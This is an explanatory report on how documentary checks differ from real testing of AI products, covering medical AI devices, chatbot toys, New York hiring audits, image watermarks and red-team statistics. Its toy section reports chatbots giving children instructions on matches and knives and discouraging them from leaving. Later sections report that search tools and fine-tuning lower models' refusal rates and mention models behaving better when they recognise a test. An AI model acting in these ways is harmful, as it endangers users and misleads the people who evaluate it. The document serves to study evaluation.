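Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one. But devices that included hardware had nearly six times the recall rate of software-only devices, and a company may recall a scanner for a mechanical or electrical fault unrelated to AI. If devices with hardware are also less likely to come with a clinical study, hardware explains some of the threefold difference. Lee and colleagues did not account for this.

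Ren and colleagues did, along with many other features. In their model, a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems has a 3.7% risk of being recalled within a year if it has a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.2% to 12.7%) and a 4.9% risk if it doesn't (1.6% to 16.8%). These ranges are so wide that there may be no difference. But their method shrinks weak effects towards zero to avoid false discoveries among more than 30 variables, so it may also understate a real difference.

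Testing a product on patients before sale probably prevents some recalls, since a clinical study can reveal diagnostic errors in time for the maker to fix them. But companies that run such studies may also be more careful in other ways, and the recall data can't separate the effect of the testing from the effect of that care.

### Injury reports from AI-equipped surgery

Many suspected faults never lead to a formal recall. The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries, which manufacturers must submit and doctors may choose to. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of the reports on AI devices. The full text is available from Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

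The main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. In that time the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them in operations where the system allegedly gave the wrong position for an instrument.

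The increase is striking, but the reports don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, reports could have risen about tenfold without any change in its safety. Other features of the system may also have changed, and publicity can prompt people to report more. Two patients who had strokes after surgery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

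Most reports about AI devices may have little to do with AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's AI list, and at least 115, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. Some reports also look different after an investigation. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that problems with displaying the data had caused some of the other reports. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

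An incident report can therefore show that someone suspected a certain kind of fault and suggest what to test. For a navigation system, a laboratory could use a model head to measure the error in the displayed position with the AI functions on and then off. Reports are still worth acting on before anyone has proved the cause, as the rupture reports on PIP implants were.

### Trials with good results

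The strongest evidence for any certified medical AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. Swedish cancer charities and public funds paid for the trial.

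Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. In earlier results from the same trial, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to ecancer.

The trial mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse than usual screening, and it did. The trial is a far better basis for trust than a declaration of conformity or a test on old scans, because it measured what happened to women when radiologists used the program.

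RBfracture, a CE-marked program for detecting fractures, also did well when outsiders tested it. Researchers ran it on X-rays of 1,500 consecutive patients in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Its sensitivity was 80% to 86% and its specificity 93% to 96% across the three hospitals, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*. With its help, clinicians' sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points without an increase in false alarms. Its only weakness was in wrists, hands and fingers, where sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and over 90% at the other two.

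Accurate software doesn't always help patients, however. Reading an X-ray sooner does little to speed up diagnosis if most of the wait comes afterwards. In a British randomised trial, a program moved abnormal-looking chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the program and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*).

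### New versions, scanners and patients

*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. Version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024. A hospital that buys the program because of the trial may therefore get a version that the trial didn't test.

In this case the newer software seems to be better. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave 642 its highest risk score and the new one 689, though 11 lost the highest score with the update. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it. The new version also gave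 the highest score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774. Even when an update improves average performance, it changes which women the program flags, so a clinic would need to check its cut-off again.

The scanner can affect an AI program's performance more than the program's version does. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested ProFound AI, a CE-marked program, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three models of scanner. They first chose the best single cut-off for all three models together, then the best one for each.

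| Scanner | Cancers | AI, same cut-off for all | AI, cut-off for that scanner | Radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 94.3% |

The percentages are sensitivities. With the common cut-off, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on images from the Philips scanner, and a special cut-off detected only four of those 12. Radiologists did not have this problem with the Philips images. A company executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the result, but the company hasn't published the details.

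The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, because its maker intends it to assist radiologists and the researchers simulated letting it decide alone. The sensitivity estimate for the Philips scanner is also based on only 35 cancers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. But the difference between scanners could also mislead a radiologist who uses the program as intended, since the radiologist sees the score. The median score for cancers found at screening was 28 out of 100 on the Philips scanner and about 75 on the other two, so a doctor used to one of the other machines could easily mistake a cancer for a harmless case.

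A change of patients can have an even larger effect. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review of AI trained on adults and used on children, includes a test of a commercial program for finding lung nodules on adults' CT scans. The program found 39% of the nodules on children's scans with thin slices and 26% on those with thicker slices. In another study in the review, children's nodules were on average half the size of adults', which made them harder to find. The program was approved for adults, so these results don't contradict its certificate, but a hospital that used the program on children would be relying on a certificate that doesn't cover them.

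Results can change even when the program, the scanner model and the patients stay the same. Google's mammography program had higher sensitivity than the first human reader on 115,973 stored British mammograms (54.1% against 43.7%), with slightly lower specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected the program to 12 working screening sites, without letting it affect any woman's care, the images differed enough from the stored ones that the program needed a new cut-off.

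*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, describes a British regional programme where the AI maker's own cut-off produced a recall rate of 48.3%, meaning that nearly half of the women would have had to come back for more tests. Adjusting the cut-off to local images reduced the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled it. The upgrade did not change the AI program, so the AI maker's technical documentation could have been just as accurate afterwards as before, and an inspector who read it on both dates would have seen no difference.

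## Toys, hiring tools and content labels: AI rules checked against AI products

Medical AI at least comes with a stated use and a certificate that outsiders can compare with the results. For many other AI products, checking the documents raises more basic problems. Sometimes no rule covers a danger, so a maker can have fully compliant paperwork that omits it. In other cases, nobody can find a required document, or the document describes something other than the product in use.

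These failures need different remedies. Stricter inspection can't help where no requirement exists, and a new requirement does little good if companies can argue that it doesn't apply to them. For talking toys, the main problem is missing rules, while under New York City's law on hiring software, some documents are missing and others are misleading.

### Toys that explain how to light a match

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of four toys that use AI chatbots to talk with children. The yearly series usually covers hazards such as parts a child could swallow. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the toys were Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Companies sell them for children aged 3 to 12.

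Kumma had very few safeguards. The National (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in some conversations longer than ten minutes, discussed a range of sexually explicit topics in depth. According to PIRG's summary, quoted by FlowingData (2025), one toy brought up sexual ideas the testers hadn't mentioned. Two toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving when they said they had to go. Some toys also gave advice on where a child could find matches or knives.

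The length of the conversations matters because a tester who asked the bear a list of single questions could have missed the sexual material, and a child may well talk to a favourite toy for more than ten minutes. The results show that the toys could produce unsafe replies, but they can't be used to estimate how often a child would hear them, because the testers were looking for such replies and four toys are too few to give a rate.

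A day after the report, OpenAI, whose model Kumma used, suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy made changes after an internal safety audit. By December Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG reported that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. The fur and stuffing presumably stayed the same, so a mechanical test would have given the same result for both versions of the bear.

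Other makers defended their products. Curio told NPR that its safeguards were "meticulously designed to protect kids" and encouraged parents to monitor the conversations (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). Miko replied that its facial recognition was optional. When another group, Common Sense Media, published a report on the risks of such toys, Curio said it had worked with an outside organisation on good practice for children's online safety. The makers of Miko 3 and the Bondu toy did not respond, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). In a December 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, 49% had bought such a toy or were considering it.

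Other toys had the same problem as the bear. In December PIRG and NBC News tested five toys, two of which had also been tested in November. Particle.news' *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content, Dangerous Instructions*, a summary of the coverage, reports that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny moved from children's topics to adult themes in long conversations. A plush toy called Miiloo gave detailed instructions for using matches and knives.

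In March 2026 PIRG looked at where the toys get their AI. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that it found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT, a system meant for adults. PIRG's researchers also built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly, but only after an outsider's test, and developers did not have to pass a test to get access.

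### What toy rules say about conversation

EU toy law has detailed requirements on physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electrical safety, hygiene and radioactivity. The standards limit how loud a toy may be but do not restrict what it may talk about, so a toy can meet every mechanical and chemical requirement and still tell a child how to light matches.

The law does have a general clause that prohibits toys that endanger children's safety or health in foreseeable use. An authority could argue that Kumma's instructions violated it, but would have to do so case by case, because no standard specifies which questions a laboratory should ask, how long it should continue, or what counts as a failure. The ordinary toy tests described earlier work because someone settled these details in advance.

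The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in late 2025, partly closes the gap. Where appropriate, a maker's safety assessment will have to cover the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. However, the regulation applies only from August 2030, and it doesn't set a test for these risks.

The AI Act might apply to some of these toys sooner, from August 2028, but only if the chatbot counts as high-risk. Its purpose is to entertain, which would normally exclude it, but under the Omnibus a component can still count if its failure would endanger someone. The classification may depend largely on whether authorities regard bad advice about matches as a failure of the component or only as an unwelcome answer.

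Official testing has so far not examined what AI toys say to children. The EU's 2026 campaign on radio-controlled toys included some smart toys, but the laboratories measured radio performance, so a toy could have passed even if it told a child where to find knives.

### Hiring audits that nobody could find

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

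The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. The US federal agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although other laws against discrimination apply.

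For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
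|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it uses such a tool and gives its output enough weight. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices to candidates by email or post, and the students didn't submit applications.

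Other explanations for a missing document would mean that the employer broke the law. It might not know about the law, might be using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or might have an audit but prefer not to show it. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody can tell from outside whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

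This makes a missing audit a much weaker warning sign than a missing declaration of conformity. In the radio-interference campaigns, a missing declaration was the most dependable warning in the paperwork, since every product had to have one. The AI Act falls between these two cases, because a maker that decides its recruitment software isn't high-risk must still write an assessment that an inspector can request.

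Some employers also appear to have held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the Cornell team analysed were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

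Not publishing can be the rational choice for a company. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. A rule that requires companies to publish evidence against themselves needs an authority that can identify companies that don't.

### The same 32 companies, checked twice

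The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

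If all 17 problems are real and include the one the department found, its check caught about 6% of what a more careful reader found. If only half are real, it caught about 12%. In both cases, the shallow check missed most of the problems, using documents that anyone could read online.

Neither office tested any software, so that percentage isn't a detection rate like those for lamps and USB hubs. Both offices did documentary checks of the same material, and the difference between their results measures how much the findings depend on the reviewer. The European campaigns couldn't measure this because each product's declaration normally had only one reviewer. The 17 also can't be expressed as a share of the 32 companies, because one company may account for several violations.

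The problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt list them in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting Group, which itself carries out such audits. Deciding whether an auditor is independent, or whether the data suit the purpose, takes more than confirming that a web page exists. The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but the Comptroller found that it didn't use the workbook or consult the office for the 32 companies.

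The choice of companies also limited what either office could find. The 32 came from lists, published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), of employers known to have posted an audit. The sample left out employers that had posted nothing, so the 17 potential violations don't show how many employers failed to post an audit.

To find those, the department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's telephone line never reached it. In one case the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Even a well-run complaints line would probably have received few calls, since rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them.

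The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to consult technical experts and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to search systematically for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 possible violations the Comptroller had identified, so nobody has officially determined how many of them were real.

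The department's first argument is weak, because an office that finds one problem where another finds 17 can't infer much from how few it has seen. The argument about resources is stronger but may be weakening. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

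### Audits that may not describe the tool in use

An official who carefully reads an employer's posted audit may still learn little about how the tool treats that employer's applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 published reports.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows if there aren't enough real records, and for 9% the researchers couldn't tell. In some of the audits that used test data, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit of random scores will tend to find no bias, whatever the tool does with real people. In others, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

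The law lets an auditor pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can sometimes rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because employers set their own cut-off scores, and a different cut-off can change the impact ratio, as it changed the sensitivity of the mammography programs.

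Some employers posted identical results. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports on HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely included the same underlying analyses. All the repeated results they found were in audits by DCI Consulting Group. The pooling rule may explain the repetition, in which case it would be legal. But a job seeker reading JetBlue's audit couldn't tell whether other employers had posted the same results.

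Missing information about applicants makes the figures even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. The researchers calculated how much this could change the results by assuming, for one group at a time, that all the missing applicants belonged to it. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

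If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. Suppose there are also 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all of them are women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 out of 150 (27%), if none of the 50 were selected, to 90 out of 150 (60%), if all were. With the men's rate still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so the data are compatible with serious discrimination against women or with a preference for them.

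By this method, 70% of the published impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is a deliberately extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they are instead spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share falls to 28%.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one published ratio below 0.8. That is closer to the Cornell result than it sounds, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one of them is low.

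The audits often lacked basic facts about the tools too. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a tool's 2023 and 2024 audits covered the same software. A few of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the previous year's period. An employer could therefore post a new audit each year, as required by law, without anyone having checked how the current version treats applicants.

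Most of these shortcomings are legal, in the researchers' view, so stricter enforcement alone wouldn't remove them. The AI Act requires technical documentation to state the version and describe the test data, which would help. But the documentation isn't public, so a university team couldn't collect 116 examples and compare them.

### Marks in AI-generated images

Labels on AI-generated content are easier for outsiders to check because the evidence is in the product. The AI Act requires providers of image generators to put a machine-readable mark in every image showing that it is artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake, a realistic but false image of a real person, place or event, must also disclose that it is artificial.

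Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). They made at least two images with each, asking for "A PhD student" and, in most cases, for a fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. Then they searched the image files for marks and read the providers' documentation and any available code. The table groups their results by how each generator gets its AI model.

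| Source of the model | Generators | Marked | Only some images marked | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Another company's, named by the provider | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Models and apps on the sharing site Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Not disclosed | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 50 | 14 | 5 | 31 |

Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) had some kind of machine-readable mark. Visible labels were rarer. Four generators always added one, and five more did so only in the free version or if the user wanted it. Only Adobe's Firefly had both a consistent machine-readable mark and a permanent visible label.

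None of this was illegal. The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December. The generators in the study were all available in 2025, so the figures are a baseline and not a compliance rate. Large providers may well have caught up since. Enforcing the rules against small apps is harder, since only three of the 40 providers outside the Hugging Face group were based in the EU, where authorities can reach them most easily.

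Many of the marks that did exist were easy to remove. Twelve generators wrote a note into the image's metadata, the descriptive text stored alongside the picture. Anyone can delete this note, and social media sites often strip it out automatically. Six generators had only a plain note of this kind. The AI Act requires marks to be robust as far as technically feasible, and the researchers doubt that such notes qualify. Eight generators put an invisible watermark in the pixels, which is harder to remove, but five of them did so only on some images.

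The documents were unreliable in both directions. Six of the eight providers with invisible watermarks hadn't disclosed them, so an inspector who only read their websites would have recorded them as unmarked. The inspector could just as easily have made the opposite mistake with apps built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both companies publish watermarking tools and describe them openly. Their documentation was accurate for the models, but many of the apps produced images without the watermark.

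The 38% count could be too low. The researchers may have missed marks that providers hadn't disclosed, and some apps had no download button, so saving the image another way may have destroyed its metadata. The count could also be too high, because they counted a generator as marked if its documentation said so, even where they couldn't detect the mark themselves.

They have published their detection software, so an authority could repeat the test on today's generators at little cost, without asking any company for a file. But the test works only for marks that outsiders can read. Meta says that it adds an invisible watermark to its AI images but has not released the software needed to detect it. To check such a provider, an inspector would have to get the detector from the company or take its word, and taking its word would be another documentary check.

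## What a limited test can prove about an AI system

A single pull test on the cable of a lighting chain covers many situations, because a cable that holds at the force the standard sets will also hold under a gentler pull. With software that responds to text or pictures, passing one test doesn't guarantee passing a similar one. A chatbot in a toy may refuse to explain how to light a match, then explain it when a child words the question differently, and nobody can list all the ways a child might ask. Testers can only try a sample of inputs, count the failures and estimate how often the system would fail on the rest.

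### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of its inputs, and a tester tries *n* inputs chosen independently and at random. Each trial has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

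By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20.

Ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound on the fault rate to about 1 in 6,300. A test of 100 trials is far too small for rare faults, because a system that fails once in 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of passing it without a failure. The table gives the chance of a failure-free test for other combinations.

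| Trials | Fails on 1 in 100 inputs | Fails on 1 in 1,000 | Fails on 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | Under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Two of these rows match real tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight widely used sets of test questions for AI models. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100.

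Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. A test can provide good evidence about common faults even if it provides hardly any about rare ones. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the tester learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

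Testing for fairness requires more trials. To show that a system fails less than 1% of the time in each of 20 user groups, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure per group, or 6,000 in all. If the tester instead divided 300 trials evenly among the groups, each would get 15, and even with no failures, the failure rate in any one group could still be up to 18%.

Even 6,000 trials is a somewhat low estimate, because each of the 20 conclusions has its own chance of being wrong at 95% confidence. Keeping the risk of wrongly clearing any of the 20 groups below 5% requires 99.75% confidence for each one. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, describes a formula for other confidence levels. At 99.75%, the 3 in the rule becomes a 6, and the total rises to about 12,000 trials.

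Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm before trusting a finding of none. AI testers can also miss failures, since they often use another AI model to score thousands of answers. If the scoring model detects only half of the failures, a test of *n* answers with no recorded failures supports an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate, instead of 3/*n*.

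### Independent trials that resemble real use

Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few originals. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too, so these prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide as much information as about 150 independent ones.

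Published results don't always allow this correction. In its report on Claude 2, an older model, the AI company Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response worse than a plain refusal. Kaur calculates that the true share of such prompts could be from 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't give the number of bad responses. The share of bad responses is the rate that matters to users, and nobody outside the company can calculate it.

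The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a CV sorter handles every CV correctly except those with a career break, and none of the 300 test CVs has one. The clean run is a fair result for CVs without career breaks. But if 10% of an employer's applicants have taken a career break, the system will fail on all of those applicants' CVs, and testing another 30,000 CVs without career breaks wouldn't reveal the problem. Hospitals had this problem when a new scanner changed the results of a mammography program.

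Kaur measured how closely two of the best-known prompt sets resemble 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. On a scale where higher means more alike, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real questions. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers type and be good tests of misuse, because they were written to imitate attacks, while the real questions came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

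(A model that behaves better when it recognises a test also breaks the link between the test and real use, which is a matter for experiments.)

### What happens to an old result when the system changes

A maker can change an AI product after the test without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to models that customers use over the internet. All nine use version labels of some kind, and five document a way to keep using one fixed version. Only two publish a full list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models.

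None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one in the safety report. That isn't evidence that any company secretly swapped models, and Abraham and Bucknall could see only public information. But an inspector still faces the thin-cable problem and has no sample to test in the laboratory.

Updates can make a product safer or less safe. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight models from four families across two phases. The success rate of harmful prompts rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the least safe, so the ranking did not show whether a family was becoming safer or less safe.

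Customers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Many companies fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can remove safety features even when the examples contain nothing harmful. It also reports that trivial differences in the fine-tuning set-up changed the safety results by a surprising amount, so a test of one fine-tuned copy may be a poor guide to the safety of another.

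Connecting a model to outside information can change its behaviour while the model itself stays the same. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models the same harmful requests with and without the ability to look things up. The table shows what share of one set of requests the models refused.

| Model | No outside data | With Wikipedia | With web search |
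|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral 0.3-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

Adding instructions to consider safety raised the refusal rate with web search for three of the five models, but none returned to its original rate. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less affected, but the drop in refusals is still a reason to test the complete product. Filtering the web pages probably wouldn't be enough, because *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that the harmful content in its experiments came from the model and not from the pages. It also cites work in which models complied more readily with harmful requests when they had a browser or other tools, even though nobody was trying to manipulate them.

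### When a modified system becomes a new product

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system legally becomes a new one, and needs a new conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes over the maker's duties. Changes that the maker planned, assessed and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning in use.

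*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to hypothetical cases, several of which have no clear answer.

| Change | Is it a new system in law? |
|---|---|
| A retailer takes a tool assessed for ranking shop-floor applicants, uses it for staff promotions as well and adds video analysis | Probably, if the first assessment did not foresee this |
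| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear, unless the maker planned for it |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool | Depends on whether the first assessment covered such upgrades |
| A company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot | Yes, and the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

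Judging one product at a time can also miss how a change in one product affects another. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital program estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second program uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The maker of the first program improves it under a plan declared in advance, so it probably remains the same system in law. The alarm program is unchanged, but it now receives risk scores unlike those in its tests and may perform worse.

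A maker can reduce the number of new assessments by describing a wide range of future changes in the first one. This is reasonable if the maker also tests across that range. Otherwise, the file will cover products that nobody has tested.

The Commission's general guide to product law says that after a substantial modification, makers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This is sensible for a lighting chain, since a new plug does not affect the insulation further along the cable. It is much harder to apply to an AI model because, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, changing a model's parameters can change its behaviour anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the update. The cautious course is therefore to repeat all the tests.

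The repeat test has to be large too. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If a smaller test shows no change, it may have been too small to detect one.

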